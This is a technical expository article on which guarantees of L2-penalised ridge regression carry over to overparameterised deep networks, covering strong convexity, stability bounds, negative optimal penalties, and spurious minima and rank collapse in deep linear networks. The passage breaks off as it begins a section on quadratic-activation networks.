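# L2 regularisation in overparameterised deep networks: which guarantees of convex linear models carry over

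## What an L2 penalty guarantees in a linear model

L2 regularisation fits a statistical model by minimising the training loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians call the linear version ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970. Mathematicians had already used the same method for integral equations, under the name Tikhonov regularisation. People who train neural networks routinely use the L2 penalty or a close relative called weight decay.

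The theory for linear models is old and fairly complete. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, a simple algorithm finds it at a known speed, and formulas describe how the penalty changes the fit and how far test error can exceed training error. The proofs rely on convexity, which means that the loss never curves downwards in any direction. A deep network's loss is not convex, and the network is usually overparameterised, with enough weights to fit the training data exactly in many different ways. Because none of the linear guarantees carries over automatically, it helps to see where each one uses convexity.

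### Ridge regression

Take $n$ training examples, each an input vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers with a target $y_i$. A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights. With the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$, ridge regression minimises

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term is the training loss, here the squared loss. The second is the L2 penalty, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets its strength. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for $w$ gives

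$$\hat w = \left(\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top y .$$

When $d$ exceeds $n$, the matrix $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible for any data. Papers scale $\lambda$ differently. For example, *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) sums the squared errors, whereas $F$ averages them, so its $\lambda$ is $n$ times the one used here.

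### Five guarantees

The first guarantee is that $F$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed positive amount. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives whose eigenvalues are the curvatures, is $X^\top X/n + \lambda I$. The data contribute a curvature of zero or more in each direction, and the penalty adds $\lambda$ to all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which restates the standard optimisation theorems in an appendix, defines a function as $\mu$-strongly convex if it stays convex after one subtracts $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$. For $F$, $\mu$ is at least $\lambda$. $F$ therefore cannot have two different minimisers, because the point halfway between them would have a strictly lower value. The same argument works for any convex loss, and for some losses the penalty also guarantees that a minimiser exists.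 For example, logistic regression without a penalty has no minimiser when a plane can separate the two classes, because scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the loss.

Strong convexity also settles the matter of stationary points, the points where the gradient is zero. For any two weight vectors $v$ and $w$,

$$F(v) \ge F(w) + \nabla F(w)\cdot(v-w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-w\|^2 .$$

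If the gradient of $F$ is zero at $w$, then $F(v) > F(w)$ for every other $v$. So $w$ is the unique minimiser, and an algorithm that stops at a stationary point has found it.

The third guarantee concerns how fast gradient descent converges. Each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, from the weights. Let $L$ be the largest curvature and $\mu$ the smallest. With $\eta = 1/L$, the gap to the minimum shrinks like $(1-\mu/L)^k$ after $k$ steps, whereas the standard guarantee for convex losses is only a gap of order $1/k$. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) derives a somewhat better rate for a step size of $2/(L+\mu)$, a factor of $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ per step, which still approaches 1 as $\kappa$ grows. In an overparameterised linear model,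 the data leave some directions flat, so $\mu$ is exactly $\lambda$ and a weaker penalty gives a slower guaranteed rate.

What the penalty does to the fit is easiest to see through the singular value decomposition, which splits the input space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $s$. For the matrix $X/\sqrt n$, the number $s^2$ is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised least-squares coefficient in each direction by

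$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}.$$

A direction with $s^2 = 9\lambda$ keeps 90% of its coefficient, one with $s^2=\lambda$ keeps half, and one with $s^2=\lambda/9$ keeps a tenth. Where $s$ is zero, the data contain no information about the weight in that direction, and the penalty sets it to zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of the weight vectors that fit the data best.

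Minimising the training loss subject to a cap on $\|w\|$ gives the same solutions as the L2 penalty. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the penalty and the constraint as equivalent in general. Whether or not the loss is convex, if $\hat w$ minimises the penalised loss, then no vector of equal or smaller norm has a lower training loss, because it would also have a lower penalised loss. The converse, that every binding cap corresponds to some $\lambda$, relies on convexity and can fail without it. Even in the linear case, the $\lambda$ that corresponds to a given cap depends on the data.

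The fifth guarantee, a statistical one, limits how much any single training example can change the weights and predictions. If we delete example $i$ from the average but keep the factor $1/n$, the objective has a new minimiser $w'$. At $w'$, the gradient of the original objective is just the deleted example's term, $\frac1n(w'\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$. If no input is longer than $\rho$ and no error exceeds $r$, this gradient has length at most $r\rho/n$. By strong convexity, a point where the gradient has length $g$ is at most $g/\lambda$ from the minimiser. So the weights move by at most $r\rho/(\lambda n)$, and any prediction changes by at most $r\rho^2/(\lambda n)$. Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an addition, so it at most doubles these bounds.

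Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this insensitivity into a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. They say that an algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one example changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta$. For ridge regression with targets and predictions between 0 and $B$, they obtain $\beta \le 2\rho^2B^2/(\lambda n)$. Their general theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

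$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The dimension $d$ appears nowhere, which is what makes the result attractive for overparameterised models.

For example, let $\rho=B=M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$. At $\lambda=0.01$ the gap averaged over training sets is at most $2\beta=0.04$, which is useful, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 9.8, and the loss cannot exceed 1. At $\lambda=1$ the 95% bound falls to about 0.11, but the penalty then removes at least half of the coefficient in every direction, because $s^2$ is at most 1 for inputs of this length. Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledge this trade-off. They say that an algorithm that is stable in their sense has to make a significant number of training errors, and they see no hope of good bounds from this method for algorithms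 that simply minimise training error. That rules out interpolation, which means fitting every training example exactly, as many deep networks do.

### One data point, two weights

The smallest overparameterised problem has a single example, $x=(1,1)$ with target $y=2$, and the loss $\frac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. Without a penalty, every point on the line $w_1+w_2=2$ is a perfect solution, including $(1,1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(1000,-998)$. With the penalty, the two gradient equations are $w_1+w_2-2+\lambda w_1=0$ and the same with $\lambda w_2$. Subtracting one from the other shows that $w_1=w_2$, and so

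$$w_1=w_2=\frac{2}{2+\lambda}.$$

The L2-penalised solution is the minimum-norm solution $(1,1)$ multiplied by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2=2$. The penalised loss has curvature $2+\lambda$ along $(1,1)$, the direction that changes the prediction, and $\lambda$ along $(1,-1)$, the direction that does not.

Gradient descent at $\lambda=0.1$ with step size $1/2.1$, starting from $(3,-1)$, corrects the error along $(1,1)$ completely in the first step. Along $(1,-1)$, where only the penalty acts, each step removes just $1/21$ of the remaining error, so this direction determines the overall speed of convergence. Reducing the error along it by a factor of 100 takes 95 steps. At $\lambda=0.001$, with step size $1/2.001$, the same reduction takes about 9,200 steps.

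Gradient descent from $(0,0)$, by contrast, reaches the solution in one step at any $\lambda$, because the gradient there points along $(1,1)$ and the weights never acquire a component along $(1,-1)$. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, point out that in any linear regression with more weights than examples, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so unpenalised gradient descent from zero arrives at the minimum-norm solution. It also converges at a geometric rate. Strong convexity is sufficient for such a rate, but so is the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining gap in the loss. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, collect proofs for both cases. In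 least squares, then, the penalty provides uniqueness and speed from any starting point, but with a good starting point it is often unnecessary.

### A positive penalty need not lower test error

The five guarantees make the problem well behaved and limit the generalisation gap, but they do not ensure that the penalised model predicts better than the unpenalised one.

Hoerl and Kennard proved that when a linear model has fewer weights than examples and $X^\top X$ has full rank, some positive $\lambda$ always reduces the expected squared error of the estimated weights. For small $\lambda$, shrinkage reduces the error from noise in proportion to $\lambda$, while the squared bias it adds grows only in proportion to $\lambda^2$, so the total error falls. This argument fails when there are more weights than examples. The minimum-norm solution is then already biased, because it sets every component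 outside the span of the training inputs to zero. On new inputs, a small $\lambda$ changes that bias to first order, and the change can increase or decrease it.

Kobak and colleagues found that with many predictors, a penalty near zero can be the best choice or close to it on real data. They used gene activity to predict 10 chemical measurements in the liver tissue of 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation picked a clearly positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest $\lambda$ they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements, and for four others the error near $\lambda=0$ was close to the best. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 64 examples, in which all predictors correlate with one another and contribute equally to the target. Above roughly 600 predictors, the best $\lambda$ was negative. At 1,000 predictors, it was −150 on their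 summed-error scale, or about −2.3 on the scale used here.

A negative $\lambda$ makes the factor in the shrinkage formula larger than 1, so it undoes shrinkage that is already there. Kobak and colleagues proved that this shrinkage can come from low-variance predictors. If $q$ random predictors, each with variance $\lambda/q$ on their scale, are added to a regression, the minimum-norm fit converges to ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ as $q$ grows. In high-dimensional data, the many low-variance directions act like these random predictors, and sometimes they regularise too much. The first guarantee fails when $\lambda$ is negative, because the curvature in the flat directions is then negative and the objective falls without limit. The closed form still defines an estimator (with a pseudo-inverse, and if $\lambda$ is not too negative), but that estimator no longer minimises the objective.

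Earlier theory, including *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019), had found the best $\lambda$ to be positive. Kobak and colleagues trace the disagreement to that theory's assumption that the true weights point in a random direction. In their simulation the weights point along the direction of highest variance. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) justified the negative optimum theoretically, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gave more general conditions. As the numbers of examples and weights grow at a fixed ratio, the best $\lambda$ is never negative if there are fewer weights than examples and the test data follow the training distribution. With more weights than examples, it is negative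 when the true weights align strongly enough with the high-variance directions, relative to the noise. If the relation between inputs and targets shifts between training and testing, it can be negative even with fewer weights than examples.

Tuning the penalty is still useful because it can remove double descent. In double descent, test error rises to a peak around the point where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data, then falls as more weights are added. The same peak can appear as the number of examples grows, so that more data increases test error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best ridge penalty removes the peak in both cases for Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. When the number of examples grows, the best penalty is $d\sigma^2/\|w^*\|^2$ on the summed-error scale,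 where $d$ is the number of weights, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $w^*$ is the vector of true weights. With this penalty, expected error falls as the singular values of the data matrix rise, and adding an example never lowers them. The result does not extend to all input distributions. The same paper constructs a two-dimensional problem, with one clean and one very noisy coordinate, where the expected error of tuned ridge rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

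Finding the best $\lambda$ can also be difficult, because the test error of ridge regression can have two separate dips as $\lambda$ varies, and a search that stops at the first may miss the lower one. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed that this can happen when features have different scales, and they observed the same shape in neural networks.

### What changes in a network

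A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice in theoretical work is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. A network with two layers of weights and $m$ hidden units, or neurons, computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x),$$

and the L2 penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squares of all the $a_j$ and all the entries of the $w_j$. One piece of the linear picture survives in this setting. When the network is wide enough to interpolate, which $m\ge n$ makes possible, the penalised solutions converge as $\lambda\to0$ to the interpolating networks with the smallest sum of squared weights, as *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) notes. That is a statement about global minimisers, though, and gradient descent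 may end up elsewhere.

The output of this network is homogeneous of degree 2, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive $c$ multiplies the output by $c^2$. A ReLU network with $k$ layers and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree $k$, while the linear model has degree 1. Homogeneity within a neuron also means that doubling $w_j$ and halving $a_j$ leaves the function unchanged. This generally changes the penalty, so two networks that compute the same function can have different penalties.

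The product of weights in different layers also destroys convexity, and two weights are enough to show it. Let $f(x)=abx$, with one example $x=1$, $y=1$, so that the penalised loss is

$$\frac12(ab-1)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the curvatures are $\lambda+1$ and $\lambda-1$. For $\lambda<1$ the second is negative, so the origin is a strict saddle, a stationary point with at least one direction of negative curvature. Gradient descent avoids such saddles from almost every starting point. The minimiser is no longer unique, because the loss is lowest at both $a=b=\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $a=b=-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, although both compute the same function. For $\lambda\geq1$ the origin is the only minimiser, and the network outputs zero.

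The L2 penalty still raises every curvature by $\lambda$, as in ridge regression. But the unpenalised loss can now have negative curvature, and the penalised loss curves upward in every direction only where $\lambda$ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature. In the example, no $\lambda$ achieves this everywhere, because at a point $a=b=t$ the curvature along $(1,-1)$ is $\lambda+1-t^2$, which is negative when $t^2>\lambda+1$. At the two minimisers, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the curvatures are $2\lambda$ and $2(1-\lambda)$, both positive.

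Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, proved a version of this local statement for ReLU networks with the L2 penalty. The penalised loss is piecewise strongly convex on an open set of weights which, under some conditions, contains all the global minimisers. Local minima in that set are isolated from one another, and every stationary point in it where the loss is differentiable is a local minimum. In experiments on three image-classification problems, the property held almost everywhere along the training paths. However, there can be many isolated minima, and the result does not show that they have equal loss. Some may be spurious, meaning that the loss there is lower than at all neighbouring points but higher than the global minimum. A convex loss has no spurious minima, but gradient descent on a non-convex loss can get stuck at one.

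One identity does carry over to networks unchanged. A step of gradient descent on the penalised loss is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,(\nabla \ell(w)+\lambda w)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla \ell(w),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss alone. The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient step combined with weight decay, the shrinking of every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. The algebra makes no use of convexity, and it holds equally for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, state the correspondence as a proposition: the matching $\lambda$ is the decay fraction divided by the step size. Someone who halves the step size and leaves the decay fraction alone has therefore doubled the penalty. The equality fails under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient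 by its past magnitude, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that momentum, which averages gradients over many steps, breaks it too.

### Five questions for each kind of network

Each of the five guarantees becomes a question that one can put to any particular kind of network.

1. Does a minimiser exist, and is it unique? Swapping two hidden neurons never changes the output, so at best one can hope for a unique function, or for weights that are unique up to such symmetries.
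2. Are there bad stationary points, either spurious local minima or saddles that are not strict?
3. How fast does gradient descent converge, and how does the speed depend on $\lambda$?
4. What does the penalty do to the learned function? The useful quantity here is the representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can realise a given function. For a linear model with one output it is just $\|w\|^2$.
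5. What does the penalty imply for test error, whether through a bound on the generalisation gap or through measured improvement?

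## Deep linear networks with two layers and with more

A deep linear network is a neural network with no activation functions. With $L$ weight matrices, it computes $f(x)=W_L\cdots W_1x$, which a single matrix could also compute. The extra layers only make the loss non-convex in the weights and apply the L2 penalty to the factors $W_1,\dots,W_L$ instead of their product. If a guarantee fails here, it fails only because the layers are multiplied together.

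Most of the theorems below assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The squared loss then equals, up to a constant, the squared distance between the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ and a fixed target matrix $Y$, so training amounts to factorising $Y$ under a penalty.

### Two scalars

The two-weight example with target 1 already showed a saddle at the origin and two minimisers. With a general target $m>0$ the objective is

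$$F(a,b)=\frac12(ab-m)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

At the origin the Hessian has $\lambda$ on the diagonal and $-m$ off it. Its eigenvalues are $\lambda+m$ along $(1,-1)$ and $\lambda-m$ along $(1,1)$.

To find the minimisers, fix the product $p=ab$ and ask how small the penalty can be. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2\ge0$,

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}\ \ge\ |ab|,$$

with equality exactly when $|a|=|b|$. So the cheapest way to build a product is to balance the factors, and the least possible penalty is $\lambda|p|$. Minimising $F$ over the weights is therefore the same as minimising

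$$\frac12(p-m)^2+\lambda|p|$$

over $p$. This function is convex, and its minimiser is $p=m-\lambda$ if $m>\lambda$ and $p=0$ otherwise.

In ridge regression, the only drawback of adding curvature is that it shrinks the solution. Here, removing the negative curvature at the origin requires $\lambda\ge m$, and at that strength the solution is zero.

The two-layer network also shrinks the target differently from ridge regression. With one weight and the input $x=1$, ridge regression shrinks the target $m$ to $m/(1+\lambda)$, which never reaches zero. The two-layer network subtracts $\lambda$ from the target and stops at zero, as in the lasso (regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights). At $\lambda=1$, ridge regression shrinks targets of 3 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.25, while the two-layer network shrinks them to 2 and 0.

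### From scalars to matrices

For matrices, the singular values take the place of $|p|$. If the product $A=W_2W_1$ has singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$, the least value of $\frac12(\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2)$ is their sum, the nuclear norm of $A$, which is a convex function of $A$. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs*, give the representation cost at any depth, for hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of input and output:

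$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\ \sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|^2 \;=\; L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten-$2/L$ quasi-norm. For $L>2$ the exponent $2/L$ is below 1, so the triangle inequality fails and the quasi-norm is not a norm. The cost is also no longer convex. For a given sum of singular values, it is lower when there are a few large ones than when there are many small ones. The table gives the cost of two matrices with the same sum. Nonlinear networks have an analogous cost.

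| Layers | Two singular values of 1 | One singular value of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.49 |

With one layer, which is ridge regression, the penalty is lower when the fit is spread over both directions. With two layers the penalty is the same either way, and with three or more it is lower for the matrix of lower rank.

Balance holds at every stationary point, not only at the minimisers. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove it in two lines. Take the equation that sets the gradient for layer $l$ to zero and multiply it on the right by $W_l^\top$. Take the one for layer $l+1$ and multiply it on the left by $W_{l+1}^\top$. The terms that come from the data are now identical, so subtracting leaves

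$$\lambda\, W_lW_l^\top=\lambda\, W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}.$$

All layers therefore have the same nonzero singular values. Without a penalty, the equation becomes $0=0$ and does not constrain the layers, so unpenalised networks can have badly unbalanced solutions.

### With three layers, zero is always a local minimum

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, plot a three-weight example. They write the objective as

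$$(m-w_1w_2w_3)^2+\frac{\lambda}{3}(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2),$$

without the factors of one half, so their $\lambda$ is three times the one used above. Take $m=3$ and $\lambda=4$. Balanced weights are again the cheapest, and the objective becomes a function of the product $p$ alone:

$$(3-p)^2+4|p|^{2/3}.$$

The function equals 9 at $p=0$. Because the term $|p|^{2/3}$ rises infinitely steeply from zero, the function first climbs to about 9.27 near $p=0.10$. It then falls to its global minimum of about 7.3 near $p=1.93$, where each weight has magnitude 1.24. Zero is therefore a spurious strict local minimum.

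The same thing happens for every positive $\lambda$. If all three weights equal a small positive number $t$, the product lowers the squared error by about $2mt^3$, while the penalty adds $\lambda t^2$. For small enough $t$, the penalty is larger than the reduction in error, however small $\lambda$ is. With $L$ layers the reduction is of order $t^L$, so this holds at any depth of three or more. With two layers, the reduction and the penalty are both of order $t^2$, and which is larger depends on how $m$ compares with $\lambda$.

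Without the penalty, the origin of the three-layer problem is a saddle, though not a strict one, because the whole Hessian is zero there. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) proves that every local minimum of an unpenalised deep linear network with squared loss is global if the data matrices have full row rank. The penalty therefore creates a spurious minimum at the origin that the unpenalised loss did not have, whereas in a convex model it can only make the landscape better behaved. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) also shows, from a formula for the global minima, that weight decay can create bad minima at zero when there is more than one hidden layer, but not when there is only one.

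The risk that gradient descent gets stuck at the minimum at zero grows with $\lambda$. For a weak penalty, the saddle between the two minima of the three-weight problem lies where each weight is about $\lambda/(3m)$. At $m=3$ and $\lambda=0.01$ that is 0.0011, so gradient descent ends at zero only if it starts or passes very close to it. At $\lambda=4$ the saddle is at 0.46, and gradient descent can end at zero from much farther away.

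### A complete list of stationary points

Chen and colleagues find every stationary point of the penalised factorisation problem, for any target matrix, any layer widths and a separate penalty for each layer. When all layers share one $\lambda$ (on the scale of the two-scalar example), the description is fairly simple. A stationary point picks some of the singular directions of $Y$ and ignores the others. In a direction with target singular value $y$, every layer has the same singular value $w$, which solves

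$$w^{L-2}\,(y-w^L)=\lambda .$$

With two layers, this equation gives $w^2=y-\lambda$, the earlier soft-thresholding rule. With three or more layers, the left side of the original equation starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls as $w$ increases. There are therefore two positive solutions when the penalty is weak and none when it is strong.

At depth 2 the landscape is benign, meaning that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Chen and colleagues take this result from earlier work. For depth 3 and above, they prove the following.

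- A stationary point is a local minimum if it picks the $r$ largest singular values of $Y$, for some $r$, and uses the larger solution $w$ in each of those directions. The origin is the case $r=0$.
- It is a strict saddle if it uses the smaller solution anywhere, or if it passes over a larger singular value in favour of a smaller one.
- It is a non-strict saddle if it picks the largest singular values but the two solutions coincide in one of the directions.

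A local minimum is global when each singular value also solves its own scalar problem.

Suppose that $Y$ is diagonal with entries 5 and 3, the network has three layers, and $\lambda=4$ on Kamber and Parhi's scale. The objective then has three kinds of local minimum. Its value is 34 at the origin, 20.1 at the rank-one solution that fits only the 5, and 18.4 at the global minimum, which fits both entries. The solution that fits only the 3 is a strict saddle, because the network can lower its error without changing the penalty by rotating the direction it has learned towards the larger entry.

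Non-strict saddles could also trap gradient descent, but they are rare. They appear only if the peak height in the equation above equals $\lambda$ for some singular value of $Y$. In general, Chen and colleagues show that every stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle if and only if

$$\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_L\;\neq\; y_i^{2(L-1)}\;\frac{(L-2)^{L-2}\,L^L}{(2L-2)^{2L-2}}$$

for each singular value $y_i$ that the network is wide enough to represent. (This is an algebraic simplification of their formula.) The condition excludes only finitely many values of the product, so a generic choice of penalty satisfies it. Gradient descent from a random start then almost always converges to a local minimum. That is a weaker guarantee than the one for ridge regression, because the minimum may have the wrong rank.

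You cannot tell a spurious minimum from the global one by the local shape of the loss. Chen and colleagues plotted random two-dimensional slices of the loss around two minima of a four-layer problem with hidden layers of width 5. The global minimum had value 39.47 and the spurious one 59.31, and both looked bowl-shaped.

### Unique functions, and a sudden collapse to zero

The global minimisers are not unique as weights. One can flip the signs of two scalar factors, or rotate the output of one layer and undo the rotation in the next, without changing the product or the penalty. Kamber and Parhi asked whether the product itself is unique, and found that it almost always is. They use the fact that the product must have the same singular vectors as the target, so the matrix problem splits into one scalar problem for each singular value $y$:

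$$\min_{p\ge0}\ (y-p)^2+\lambda p^{2/L}.$$

For $L\ge3$ this has a single solution unless $y$ exactly equals a threshold, where zero and a positive solution tie. With $q=2/L$ the threshold is

$$\left(1-\tfrac q2\right)\lambda^{\frac{1}{2-q}}(1-q)^{\frac{q-1}{2-q}},$$

which for three layers is about $0.877\,\lambda^{3/4}$. The targets with a singular value exactly there have measure zero, so a randomly drawn target has a unique solution with probability 1. It follows that each layer has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of its sum of squared weights) at every global minimiser.

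Singular values below the threshold become zero in the solution, and if $\lambda$ is large enough to put all of them below it, the network outputs zero. This also happens in two-layer networks, but there the solution shrinks continuously to zero, while with three or more layers it jumps to zero from a positive value. At the threshold, where the zero and positive solutions have the same regularised loss, the positive solution is $(L-2)/(L-1)$ times the target, which is half of it at depth 3 and two thirds at depth 4.

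The three-weight example with $m=3$ shows all the cases. As $\lambda$ increases from 0 to about 5.15, on Kamber and Parhi's scale, the product of the weights at the global minimum falls from 3 to 1.5. Zero then becomes the global minimum, and the nonzero solution remains as a spurious local minimum until $\lambda$ reaches about 6.13, where it merges with the saddle. For larger $\lambda$, zero is the only stationary point.

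Kamber and Parhi checked the threshold by running 5,000 steps of gradient descent on random Gaussian targets, using three layers for a 25-by-30 target and four for a 50-by-50 target. The learned matrix collapsed to zero once $\lambda$ passed the predicted value. They had to search exhaustively over hyperparameters at each $\lambda$ because gradient descent could otherwise have stopped at a spurious minimum.

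### How fast gradient descent converges

For scalar factors, Kamber and Parhi also compute the curvatures at the global minimisers. When the solution is not zero, $L-1$ of them equal $4\lambda/L$, and the remaining one depends on the size of the weights. A weak penalty therefore leaves nearly flat directions, much as in overparameterised ridge regression. For matrices, the rotations join the minimisers into continuous sets, so some curvatures are exactly zero and strong convexity fails even locally.

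*Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) proves a weaker property in its place, called an error bound. Near the set of stationary points, the distance to that set is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. The result requires hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of input and output, and a $\lambda$ that avoids the exceptional values above (at depth 2, $\lambda_1\lambda_2\ne y_i^2$ for every positive singular value $y_i$). The error bound implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition near each stationary point, so if gradient descent converges, it does so at a geometric rate once it is close to its limit. The theorem does not cover how long it takes to get that close.

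The condition on $\lambda$ is necessary. In the two-scalar problem with $\lambda=m$, the curvature at the origin along $(1,1)$ is exactly zero. At $a=b=x$ each component of the gradient is $x^3$, so the steps shrink much faster than $x$. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, $x$ is still about $1/\sqrt{2\eta k}$. With $\eta=0.1$, reaching $x=0.01$ takes roughly 50,000 steps.

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) analyses the whole of training from a standard random initialisation. The task is to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. The signals all lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the measurements roughly preserve their lengths. The paper proves that training a sufficiently wide network has two phases. First, the reconstruction error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step until it reaches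 a level that depends on $\lambda$. Then the error stays small while the penalty slowly shrinks the part of the network that responds to measurements outside the subspace, bringing it close to zero by a total of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

The second phase is slow because only the penalty acts there, as along the direction $(1,-1)$ in the two-weight ridge example. The practical benefit is robustness, because most of the noise in a new measurement falls outside the subspace and the trained network filters that part out. In an experiment with 200-dimensional signals from a five-dimensional subspace and 100 measurements, a five-layer network was considerably more robust to Gaussian noise when trained with the penalty than without it.

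This is compatible with the spurious minimum at zero because the initial weights are far from zero and the penalty is weak, so the network fits the data long before the penalty could shrink the weights to that minimum. Laus and colleagues prove that at a known time the network has the two desired properties, a good fit on the subspace and almost no response outside it. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches the global minimum.

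### Stochastic gradient descent can lose rank but not regain it

Wang and Jacot study matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix on the assumption that its rank is low. With three or more layers, the penalised loss again has local minima of different ranks. A small $\lambda$ makes it easy to avoid minima whose rank is too low to fit the known entries. It is harder to avoid minima whose rank is too high, because they fit the known entries well but get the missing ones wrong, and plain gradient descent can get stuck at one.

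Stochastic gradient descent, which here uses one randomly chosen entry per step, keeps moving even at a minimum. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, any starting point and any $r\ge1$, it eventually enters a region around the minima of rank $r$ or less and never leaves. It enters when, by chance, every sampled entry comes from the same $r$ columns for long enough. The data then don't constrain the other columns, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

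The jumps are irreversible for the same reason that the origin is a local minimum. When a singular value has shrunk to a small $s$ in every layer, fitting the data increases it at a rate of order $s^{L-1}$, whereas weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to $s$. With $L>2$, weight decay is the stronger effect. This rules out a common model of stochastic gradient descent as gradient descent plus Gaussian noise, under which every jump would be reversible.

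The theorem is weak as a practical guarantee. The lower bound on the probability of a jump is $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix and $T$ is of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$ up to logarithms. Wang and Jacot say that the waiting time can be absurdly large. Their proof also needs sampling with replacement, while in practice people shuffle the data and use every example once per pass. If training goes on long enough, the rank falls to 1, whatever the true rank is. Laus and colleagues add that the theorem does not rule out a low-rank solution that fits the data poorly.

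The experiments do show jumps, on a 2-by-2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal, a small number $\epsilon$ below it and the remaining entry missing. Filling the gap with $1/\epsilon$ gives rank 1. With $\epsilon=0.25$, three layers, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the second singular value collapsed after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot then started new runs from different points in training, with a weaker penalty ($\lambda=0.001$) and a smaller step size. Only the runs started after the jump recovered the missing entry. With $\epsilon=0.1$, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

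If the constants hidden in $T$ are about 1, the bound for the first experiment is $2^{-50}$, so jumps must be far more likely than the theorem guarantees. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the noise, because the phases with jumps used a larger step size and a penalty 100 times stronger than the final phases did, and a strong penalty lowers the rank by itself.

### Quadratic activations

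The good behaviour at depth 2 extends to at least one nonlinear network. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, consider $k$ hidden neurons that square their inputs, with all output weights fixed at 1:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^k (w_j\cdot x)^2 = x^\top M x,\qquad M=W^\top W .$$

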